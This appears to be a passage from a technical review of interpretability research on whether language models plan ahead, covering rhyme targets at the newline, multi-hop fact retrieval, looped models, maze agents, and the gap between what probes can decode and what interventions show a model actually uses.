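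Of the 24 programming tasks that Nainani and colleagues could classify, 13 involved planning and 11 involved improvisation. The instruction-tuned version of the model solved all 24 because they had selected tasks it could solve. The base version, which lacks this later training, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. In one of its failures, the base version had features for both the right target and a wrong one, and suppressing the features for the wrong one produced the correct formula. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model choose between plans it could already form.

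### Does planning grow with model size?

Hanna and Ameisen compared five models from the Qwen-3 family, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They started with plans that reach only one word ahead, in which a small word has to agree with the one after it:

| Task | Example | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | Someone who handles financial records is **an** accountant | 458 | The two smallest models always choose "a"; the largest gets over 80% of the "an" cases right |
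| "is" or "are" | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there **is** 1 | 360 | Models below 8 billion parameters mostly fail on "is"; larger ones are perfect |
| Spanish "el" or "la" | The sea animal with eight tentacles is **el** pulpo | 411 | No model gets more than 60% of the "la" cases right |

The smaller models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb.

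In the "an" cases, features for the planned noun were active before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' mistakes. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", the more common choice. The researchers then froze all the other features, so that the noun's features could only affect the output directly. The effects became much weaker, which suggests that the features for a noun like "accountant" act partly through an intermediate feature for "an".

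These results show that the model has an early goal, different from its next output, and uses it. The evidence that a new goal produces a matching article is weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the models towards a planned noun, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put an article before it.

To study longer plans, they generated 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme, or 80% when matching vowels also counted. It appeared to write most of the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near the end, features that activate as a line is about to finish directed attention back to the first line and brought its sound forward.

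The researchers then replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme. The two largest models used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. To test whether the models had chosen the earlier words to lead up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and let the model complete them, while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often for both sets of lines. The researchers conclude that an early representation affects the rhyme (forward planning), but that the models hardly choose the preceding words to suit it (backward planning).

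By this account, when the models write couplets, no later step uses the goal before the rhyme is due. But the steering supplied the new rhyme in both cases, which could hide a small contribution from the preceding words. The larger models also had a few features for specific words, such as "night", that activated shortly before the rhyme. When the researchers added such features to ordinary stories, the models occasionally wrote whole phrases such as "in the night". Any backward planning in these models may therefore cover a short phrase but not a whole line.

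### Information that only one model uses at the newline

Ma and Rui used simpler methods, probes and activation patching, to test more models. Their 14 models came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and the largest had 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first measured how well probes predict distant words in ordinary text. They had the models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and trained probes to predict the token a given number of places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, it was no better than guessing from how common each token is. In the couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far more accurately.

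The control shows that hidden states don't generally reveal a word eight tokens away. Because ordinary text has no rhyme to predict, the control doesn't rule out that the newline merely stores the first line's last word.

Probes at the rhyme word and the newline also did much better than probes at the first words of the second line. If the models passed the rhyme along from word to word, the later probes should have done about as well. The newline's advantage over the next position generally grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. In the other two families, the advantage was clear only in the largest model.

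Patching gave a very different picture. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts that differed in their rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear", and generated 20 second lines for each pair and patch. The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the hidden states of all layers at one position:

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
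| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes could read the rhyme at the newline, but changing the activations there had almost no effect. The words of the second line must therefore get the rhyme from the rhyme word itself. As far as a probe can show, these models represent the rhyme early, at the newline, but no later step uses that representation. Patching the rhyme word had a strong effect, but this fits improvisation as well as it fits planning.

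In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word worked very well in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where patching the newline started to work. With the newline patched, the rate of redirected rhymes peaked at 0.63 at layer 33 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because there were only five prompt pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Ma and Rui call this shift a handoff, in which the newline largely takes over from the rhyme word in determining the rhyme.

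Two checks support the handoff. Patching the comma between the rhyme word and the newline did almost nothing, so the effect is specific to the newline. The same shift also appeared in a separate experiment that used far more prompts and added the average difference between two rhymes to the hidden state. Applying this method at the newline in layers 30 to 40 of the model's 62 redirected 85% to 95% of rhymes. These layers are mostly in the second half of the model, so the rhyme seems to be an exception to the weak influence on later positions that Csordás and colleagues found there.

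### Five attention heads

Ma and Rui then looked for the parts of Gemma-3-27B that carry information about the rhyme to the newline. Replacing the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the newline to the rhyme word, and replaced the outputs of several at once.

Replacing up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of the rhymes. Two of these heads are in layer 30 and three are in layer 28. At the newline, the three strongest placed between 95% and 99% of their attention on the rhyme word. The difference between replacing three heads and replacing five suggests that the heads work together, which is also why testing them one at a time found nothing.

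A stricter test changed only what the heads read from the rhyme word. The same five heads redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% as many as replacing the entire newline state at the layer where that worked best. Randomly chosen heads had no effect, and neither did the perceptrons at the newline. So the newline receives the sound from the rhyme word, by a route that takes up only a few layers, and doesn't appear to compute the target itself.

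These experiments come close to changing only the goal. However, Ma and Rui scored only whether the last word rhymed, so Gemma-3-27B may not have used the stored sound until that word. Ruling this out requires looking at the words in between.

### Do the words before the rhyme change?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) designed a test for those words. They let a model write a second line, then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the ending. For example, it might see only "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model chose these words to lead to a rhyme with "brick", it should often supply "trick" even though it can no longer see "brick".

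They applied this test to 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families. In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than chance. They also steered the models by adding the average difference between two rhyme families to a single hidden state. The new rhyme came back from the steered lines about as often as the original rhyme had from the unsteered ones. In Gemma2 9B, for instance, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

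This contradicts the finding by Hanna and Ameisen that Qwen-3 models hardly plan backward. The test by Maar and colleagues is probably more sensitive, since it removes the first line and switches off the steering, so only the words of the second line can lead to the rhyme. But their steering may change more than the rhyme. Lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness or the sky, so the average difference could include a theme as well as a sound. A line about the sky might then end in "light" without any plan to rhyme. Maar and colleagues balanced the words within each family, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

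Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, mostly in lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where the words before the rhyme adapted about as well as they did with steering at the last word. The patching experiments in Gemma3 27B lacked this evidence. Together, the two studies provide evidence for all four conditions in that model, with the goal held at the newline.

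In the other models, the rhyme affects later words before it is due, so a later step does use it. But the information that affects them is stored at the word the model has just read. It is hard to call this a goal the model has formed rather than a property of the prompt that influences the whole line.

The goal in the Gemma models seems to be a sound more than a word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, had features for particular words. The weaker effect on individual words helps show that the goal in the Gemma models differs from the final output.

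Further experiments in Gemma2 9B identified two attention heads that pass information about the rhyme to later words. Throughout the second line, these heads read from both the last word of the first line and the newline, but they affect the output at only a few positions, usually near the end. In four examples, replacing only these heads' outputs with the ones they produce under steering reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the next word. One of these examples was the choice between "every trick" and "sun and rain", where the words before the rhyme already differ.

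Another result from Gemma2 9B makes passive storage less likely. A feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the newline after the first line of a couplet, when the model still had a rhyme to write, but not at the newline after the second. If the newline position automatically stored the preceding word, the feature should be active both times, because both lines end in the same sound. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at newlines, which fits the finding that steering at the newline failed in that model.

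Even Gemma3 27B can rhyme without attending to the newline, although changing the newline is enough to redirect most of its rhymes. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word, to the newline or to both. The model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both, but its lines prepared best for the rhyme when they blocked neither.

Model size doesn't explain which models use the newline. Gemma2 9B does, while the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Larger models and instruction-tuned models do tend to rhyme better, have stronger signals at the newline and score higher on the tests of planning. The reason some models move their rhyme target to the newline is still unknown.

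### Do small models commit early?

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) proposes that small transformers make a decision in early layers that later layers don't correct, even when it is wrong. Its rhyme evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, the third line of a poem ends in "about", and the model has to supply the word that ends the line beginning "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for the "-out" sound and injected one for "around" at each of the 31 positions in turn. The probability of "around" was roughly 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457.

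The paper's first version presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. According to a correction added in July 2026, the effective position is the last token of the prompt, and the newline has no causal effect in these models. The next word is the rhyme itself, so there are no words in between for a plan to shape, and a model that improvises would respond in the same way. The experiment therefore supports none of the four conditions.

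*Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026) tested this more thoroughly on small open models, using seven experimental settings and eight steering strengths. Steering at a newline never changed the outcome, even though 6 to 25 later positions could have carried its effect. The features that the experiment suppressed and injected were also inactive at the final position before the intervention, so the model had not been using them there, although inserting them could affect the output.

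The features may have been the wrong ones for the newline, because they promote saying a word immediately, while the features in Claude represented a word for later use. Still, the result is consistent with the result for the improvised couplet in Gemma-2-2B and with the weak effect of newline steering in most of the 23 models.

The claim that commitments are irrevocable has weak support. After injecting "around", Jacopin tried to override it by adding a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25. Even at twice the strength of the first injection, the probability of "back" reached only 0.000014, while that of "around" rose from 0.457 to 0.509. But the experiment kept adding "around" in layers 22 to 25, so "back" was competing with an ongoing injection in the same layers rather than with an earlier commitment. The test also lacks a run with "back" alone, which would show whether that feature can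 change the output from such late layers.

Jacopin found a similar pattern in factual questions. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the hidden states of a statement's subject changed the prediction in 22.5% of 596 cases when done in the first four layers, and in none when done in the last four. Jacopin infers that the model has made an irrevocable decision by layer 12. But the same drop would occur if the information had moved to another position by then, as the rhyme does in Gemma-3-27B. Jacopin also acknowledges that residual streams may preserve any strong signal by default, without a circuit that protects the decision.

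### What would a matrix at the newline have shown?

Ma and Rui trained and tested each of their newline probes at the same layer, so their accuracy curves are the diagonal of a cross-layer matrix. We can use the interventions on Gemma-3-27B to predict the rest of its matrix. The five heads write the rhyme sound in layers 28 and 30. If each probe learns to recognize that sound and is tested on rhyme words that were not in the training prompts, the matrix should have a block of high scores that starts at about layer 30. The block should continue almost to the last layer if no later layer interferes. Weaker scores might appear in earlier layers if other heads bring in some of the information sooner.

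Such a matrix would show when the rhyme reaches the newline and how long it keeps the same form, which is evidence for an early representation. It would leave most of the other questions open:

| Question | Matrix at the newline | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the rhyme come from? | No answer | From the rhyme word, mainly through five heads |
| Which layers matter for the output? | Probably all from about 30 up | The effect peaks at layer 33 |
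| Do later words use it? | No answer | Yes, and they start to adapt before the rhyme |
| Does the model need it there? | No answer | No, it can also use the rhyme word directly |

A researcher could also misread the matrices of other models. Probes at the newline also work in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so the matrices for these models could contain a similar block even though the models don't use the newline to rhyme.

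Adding a second matrix for the rhyme word would not reliably reveal the handoff. Ma and Rui describe a general pattern, not specific to Gemma-3-27B, in which probes there are most accurate in early layers and then get worse. This decline might be mistaken for information moving from the rhyme word to the newline. Only patching showed that the rhyme word stops mattering around layer 30 in Gemma-3-27B and continues to matter in the other models.

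## Do language models reach intermediate results in order?

A rhyme is a single distant word, but many tasks need a chain of results, each depending on the one before. In the two-hop question about Dallas, the intermediate result is Texas. If changing that result doesn't affect the answer, it is only a by-product that the model doesn't need to reach Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this question on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so a later step used the state. Their tracing also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also partly taking a shortcut. Larger studies have examined how common the two-step route is and whether its steps come in order.

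### First hop, then second hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, identifying the singer, they converted the hidden state at the end of the song's title directly into word probabilities. In about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, "Stevie" (for Stevie Wonder) was more likely there than when the prompt named another singer's song. To test the second hop, using the singer to find the mother, they changed the hidden state to make Stevie Wonder more prominent. In about 60% of cases, this brought the model's answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him.

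Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time, so the joint figure isn't evidence that the hops are linked. The results varied greatly between kinds of question, and for up to 23% of the 52 kinds, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases. Larger models showed clearer evidence of the first hop but not of the second.

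In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured when each answer appears. They first excluded questions that a model could answer by association. If it completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", for example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They then used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe whatever the state represents. The table gives the average layer at which the model first named the middle answer (John Lennon) or the final one (Yoko Ono), for questions it answered correctly:

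| Model | Layers | Middle answer at "Imagine" | Middle answer at "is" | Final answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |

Biran and colleagues found that, on average, the middle answer appeared at the end of the first hop before the final answer appeared at the last word in all six models they tested. They conclude that the model works out the first hop early and passes the result to the last word, where later layers work out the second. But at the last word, the middle answer appeared later on average than the final one in three of the six models. These averages come from partly different questions, because Patchscopes did not find every answer every time. Still, a cross-layer matrix for the last word alone could make it look as if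 the model worked out the second hop before the first.

This route could also explain why models fail questions when they know both facts, because the middle answer may arrive too late for the layers that could look up the second fact. Biran and colleagues therefore copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model another chance to process them. At least one such copy produced the right answer in up to 66% of failures. That figure is an upper limit, since a 32-layer model allows about 500 pairs of layers and success with any one pair counted. The direct evidence of lateness is weaker. In four of the six models, the middle answer appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in failures than in successes.

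### Longer chains and shortcuts

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. For Llama 3 8B, the average layers were:

| Hops | First middle answer, at the subject | Final answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The expected order held for two-hop questions, but on four-hop questions the final answer appeared even before the first middle answer. On average, GPT-J, an older model, did not show this reversal, though it had answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly.

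Such an early reading doesn't prove that the model has already computed the answer, because Patchscopes runs the hidden state through further layers, which may turn vague information that the answer is a capital city into a plausible guess. Liu and colleagues still found the reversal in Llama 3 after filtering out suspicious readings.

They also tested whether the early answer affects the final one by replacing single hidden states with those from a run in which noise obscured the question's subject. In GPT-J, replacing states in the early layers of the last few words lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing them at the subject. In Llama 3, it had much less effect than at the subject. The early answer therefore seems to be mostly a by-product in Llama 3, but a tentative answer that influences the final choice in GPT-J. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall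 many related facts at once and that later attention layers select the answer. If so, an intermediate answer that can be decoded need not be a step that the model completes before starting the next.

Shortcuts may also matter more than the 2024 studies implied. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) examined questions that models answered correctly only after fine-tuning. Success correlated with a higher probability of the final answer when the prompt left out the first relation, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". Biran and colleagues filtered out such cases, so their results describe the questions on which a model is most likely to need two steps.

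Other recent work supports the original order for two hops. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the middle answer was highly probable at the first relation by layer 5, and the final answer became more probable at the second relation in later layers. The paper conjectures that the second hop needs the state at layer 5.

Language models often fail to combine facts even when they know each one. Counts from Liu and colleagues imply that, when Llama 3 8B could answer each hop correctly on its own, it answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of three-hop and four-hop questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years that they could find only by way of another person. The models barely learned to do this, and only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Those models recalled single facts almost perfectly, but with 500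 tokens of background text they did little better than guessing on two-hop questions.

### Do harder questions use more layers?

A model that reasons one step at a time should need more layers for longer chains. Curth and colleagues tested this with their family stories, which contain 2 to 10 relations each. In one story, Ana might have a son called Ben, who has a sister called Cleo, and the text would end with "Therefore, Cleo is Ana's". The answer is a single token, so the model has to work it out within one forward pass.

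They found limited evidence of adaptation in ordinary pretrained models, apart from several larger models reaching the answers to short stories slightly earlier. When they changed one relation and patched the hidden states, information about that relation moved from its own word to other words at an earlier layer in longer stories. It also reached the last word earlier, but only in stories originally about siblings. Csordás and colleagues had found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems, perhaps because they averaged over all the tokens of an answer.

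The pattern became clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they adjusted all the weights, the right answer emerged at later layers for longer stories. It emerged at about the same depth for all lengths if they adjusted only the attention weights, in a restricted way. Yet only the models fine-tuned in this restricted way could handle stories of 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in their training data. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had learned to use all their layers on the training stories, leaving none for the extra relations in longer ones.

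In both kinds of fine-tuned model, information about earlier relations passed through the words for later relations, as if the model combined relations while reading. The patching shows that the answer depends on this information, but the model may not hold a combined result such as "grandson" partway through. The later words may only relay the separate relations.

An answer that can be read from a model's middle layers may not reach its output. The middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning favoured the right answer for up to 50% of the ten-relation stories, but its last layer did so for only 10%, and often favoured a row of underscores instead. The researchers think this may be partly because the model was trained on a different prompt format.

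### Grammars with a known order

Nobody knows in advance the correct order of steps for a family story, but an artificial grammar can supply one. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used grammars with three levels of rules. Each sentence starts as one abstract symbol, which splits into two or three symbols at the next level, and so on down to the tokens. A transformer has to predict the last token from all the others. The more levels of rules it can apply, the better it can narrow down the options, and Parley could calculate the best possible score for each number of levels.

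In the simplest version, every symbol splits into three, and the model has three layers. A probe on layer 1 predicted the last token as well as is possible using one level of rules. Probes on layers 2 and 3 did the same for two and three levels.

This match disappeared when symbols could split into two or three, because the model then also had to work out which tokens belonged together. In models with 6 and 12 layers, the most abstract symbol tested was readable from about the middle layer onwards, and the second half of the layers gradually improved the prediction. Parley compares this to a standard parsing algorithm that builds up from the tokens to the abstract symbols, then works back down, using the context to correct mistakes. Here it would be wrong to expect a cross-layer matrix with one block per level of the grammar, even though the model solves the task almost perfectly.

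Parley did not alter any hidden states, but the grammar provides other evidence that the symbols matter. During training, the symbol needed for each improvement became readable when the model's error fell to the corresponding theoretical limit. A model can't reach that limit without equivalent information, so it must use the intermediate results in some form, though possibly not the form the probe reads.

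Other studies of artificial languages also found progress from small structures to large ones. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* describes early layers that collect local patterns and later layers that combine them. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun (2025) found that successive layers captured relationships over longer distances. For natural language, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) found the same order in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, in *Derivational Probing*. The layer at which BERT assembled the larger structure affected how well it made verbs agree with their subjects, which suggests the timing matters for later steps.

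### A model that reuses its layers

In looped models such as Huginn-3.5B, each pass through the loop is closer to a true time step than an ordinary layer is. Huginn repeats four blocks of layers before it writes a token. It starts this loop from random numbers, so repeating a prompt gives slightly different hidden states, much as repeating a trial gives slightly different brain recordings.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn small arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and had it answer without writing any steps. If it calculated in order, the intermediate result, 6, should become a leading candidate before the final answer, 7. Over 16 rounds of the loop, on 67 problems that it solved, both results rose quickly in the ranking, with the final answer generally ahead. Around the sixth round, the two swapped ranks in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest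 that the model may be revising its answer in light of the intermediate result, but leave this for future work.

These averages show no clear sign of an intermediate goal, but they can't rule one out, because averaging would blur any order if the timing varied between problems. The comparison token was "the", which most digits would outrank in an arithmetic problem, so an unrelated digit would have been a better control. Lu and colleagues did no patching, so even a clear order would not have shown whether the model used the 6.

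The decoded content also depended heavily on the block and the method. One method decoded the fourth block's output into words such as "unity" and "friendships", while another decoded the same hidden state into digits. A generalization matrix for Huginn should therefore compare each block with the same block in other rounds.

Running more rounds did not give Huginn more steps of reasoning either. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% with 4 rounds to 4.9% with 32, and was no higher with 256. When it could write out its reasoning, it reached 24.9% under strict scoring.

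### How far ahead, and how many routes?

To find out how far ahead models look, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared the hidden states for a prompt with those for the tokens written after it. They trained a network to compress each set of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes, then calculated the mutual information between the codes A and B:

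I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. If each code is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, and the two always match, the mutual information is 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). If they are unrelated, it is 0.

The researchers trained small models on two main tasks. In the first, the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, and the information about later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. In the second, the prompt listed the links in a network, and the model had to write a route from a start point to a goal. On short routes with two stops between the start and the goal, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second stop than the first. The model may work backwards from the goal, but the second stop is also easier to predict because it links directly to the goal.

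Each network had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct route, its earlier hidden states contained six to eight times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. For longer routes, the ratio was between 1.4 and 1.9. The models therefore distinguish correct routes from the decoy before they start writing.

That does not establish that the model weighs alternatives. Searching backwards from the goal would find both correct routes, and the unused one could be a by-product of finding the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they did not test whether altering the information about a route changes what the model writes.

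### Reading an agent's next moves

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for longer plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid mazes. The model sees the whole maze, reasons in writing and then chooses one move. The researchers trained a small transformer as a probe to predict the next ten moves at once, using hidden states from just before or just after the written reasoning.

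After the reasoning, the probe got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before it. For sequences of five or more moves, the states from before the reasoning gave the better predictions, but the scores were low:

| Moves that must all be right | Probe before reasoning | Random guessing | Next move plus a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 25% | 41.5% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
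| 6 | 5.0% | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 3.8% | 0.006% | 3.1% |

Arghal and colleagues compared their probe with random guessing, which is too easy to beat because an agent crossing a maze often keeps going in the same direction. The last column shows scores for a probe that detects only the next move and predicts that the agent will continue that way. These scores assume that each move repeats the previous one 65% of the time, which is an invented figure. This probe does almost as well as the real one, so the real probe's scores for several moves are weak evidence of a plan unless it also beats a baseline of this kind.

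Reasoning also made the maze harder to read from the hidden states. A probe's accuracy at identifying each square's contents fell from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from representing the layout to choosing an action. But after reasoning, the model is almost certain of its next move, so the better score for one move may reflect a decision it has already written down.

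Changing the hidden states at a single layer, at the kind of tokens the probes read, did not affect the model's moves. Patching changed the moves only when applied across all layers at once, and only at the maze tokens or the token just before the move. On this evidence, the moves the probes could read are closer to a by-product than to a plan the model follows.

In another maze, the model had the intermediate goal of fetching a key to open a door. It succeeded in all 100 attempts. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key 17% of the time, so it may fetch keys partly because of an association learned in training. The researchers probed for upcoming moves only in mazes without this step, so the probes can't show whether the model represents the key as a target before moving towards it.

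## What experiment would show that a decoded plan is used in stages?

In the couplets and the mazes, probes could often read information that had no effect on what the model wrote. Neuroscientists have long argued about the same gap between what a decoder can read and what a brain uses. An experiment on staged plans would have to show that the model uses the decoded plan and that the steps occur in order.

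### Why decoding does not establish use

Many neuroscientists assume that if a decoder can read information from a pattern of brain activity, the pattern probably represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. One of their examples of the dictum is a claim by King and Dehaene about temporal generalization. The usual defence is that a linear decoder adds up weighted inputs much as a neuron does, so the brain should be able to read whatever the decoder reads. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear decoders are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between two conditions, including differences the brain ignores.

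Decoding accuracy can be a misleading measure of what a brain area represents. Most cells in the visual area MT+ respond to the direction of movement, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet in one fMRI study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, motion decoding was 86% accurate in the primary visual cortex and only 65% accurate in MT+. In one part of the monkey brain, fMRI decoders could not distinguish faces, although recordings from single neurons show that the area strongly represents their identity.

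A link between decoded information and behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues don't consider it sufficient, because a brain area may hold information that only accompanies the information the brain uses. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) recommends controlling neural activity directly, where possible, to see what changes downstream.

A probe trained on a language model may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and training probes to predict it. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small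 neural network did about as well on the real tags, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, an early language model, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make the word easier to recognize. This means that a control score depends partly on the hidden states, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for a similar reason, after a control task ranked a probe as the least selective when other tests had ranked it as the most selective.

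Even a highly selective probe may decode information the model doesn't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe could tell past from present in one network's hidden states 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from word vectors the networks were given at the start. But in an artificial task without such vectors, networks still encoded whether a string contained the letter "c", even when the researchers had inserted it at random.

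A negative probe result can mislead, although Ravichander and colleagues suggest it can be more meaningful than a positive one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could read little there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but patching them did not change the answer.

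### What interventions add, and where they can mislead

The best defense of decoding is that it only has to suggest where to intervene, because a language model, unlike a brain, allows exact interventions such as patching a single hidden state. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a three-part test, credited to Harding: a probe can read the information, removing it makes the model worse at the task, and correcting it where it is wrong makes the model better. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that the third part belongs in a definition of representation, but that part is still a useful experiment.

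However, a patched model may be in a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all of a model's natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but if the unnatural state activates a pathway that the model never normally uses, the patch can produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

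Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off showed which patches had relied on them. Measuring a patched state's distance from natural states did not help identify these patches. On a task about "he" and "she", successful patches that used a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural states than other successful patches (AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 for two common distance measures).

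A better check was to hold the neurons in later layers within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same output, and see whether the answer stayed the same. When the hidden pathways pushed single neurons out of range, this check detected them with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their values was unnatural, the AUC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

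The risk depends on the kind of intervention. Liu and Chen used an algorithm to search for the most effective direction to patch. In models with pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches on the pronoun task worked mainly through those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches seemed to depend on unusual activity. The share reached about 30% in an unmodified Qwen model on a grammar task, but only when the search had to avoid the directions the model normally uses. Copying a whole hidden state from a real run is therefore safer than searching for a direction, though the copied state may still clash with the rest of the new prompt.

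### A task with an unstated destination

The following experiment is a design that combines parts of published studies. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run it. A model reads where four items are and has to write a route to one of them, without writing any reasoning first:

| | Lamp prompt | Clock prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The lamp is in the red house, the clock in the blue house, the coin in the green house and the vase in the yellow house. | The lamp is in the blue house, the clock in the green house, the coin in the red house and the vase in the yellow house. |
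| Directions | The red house is east, the blue house north, the green house west and the yellow house south. | The red house is north, the blue house west, the green house south and the yellow house east. |
| Owners | Maya owns the lamp, Omar the clock, Ines the coin and Theo the vase. | The same |
| Request | Fetch the lamp. Walk two blocks, then turn towards the house. Route: | Fetch the clock. Walk two blocks, then turn towards the house. Route: |
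| Correct route | walk walk east | walk walk south |

The intermediate goal is the house, which the model never writes. All four houses appear in every prompt, so a probe can't identify the right one from the words alone. The next word after the colon is always "walk", so the model has no immediate use for the house there. If it works out the house at the colon, it may be preparing for the turn. (The colon stands here for whichever position turns out to hold the house, which researchers would find using half of the prompts.)

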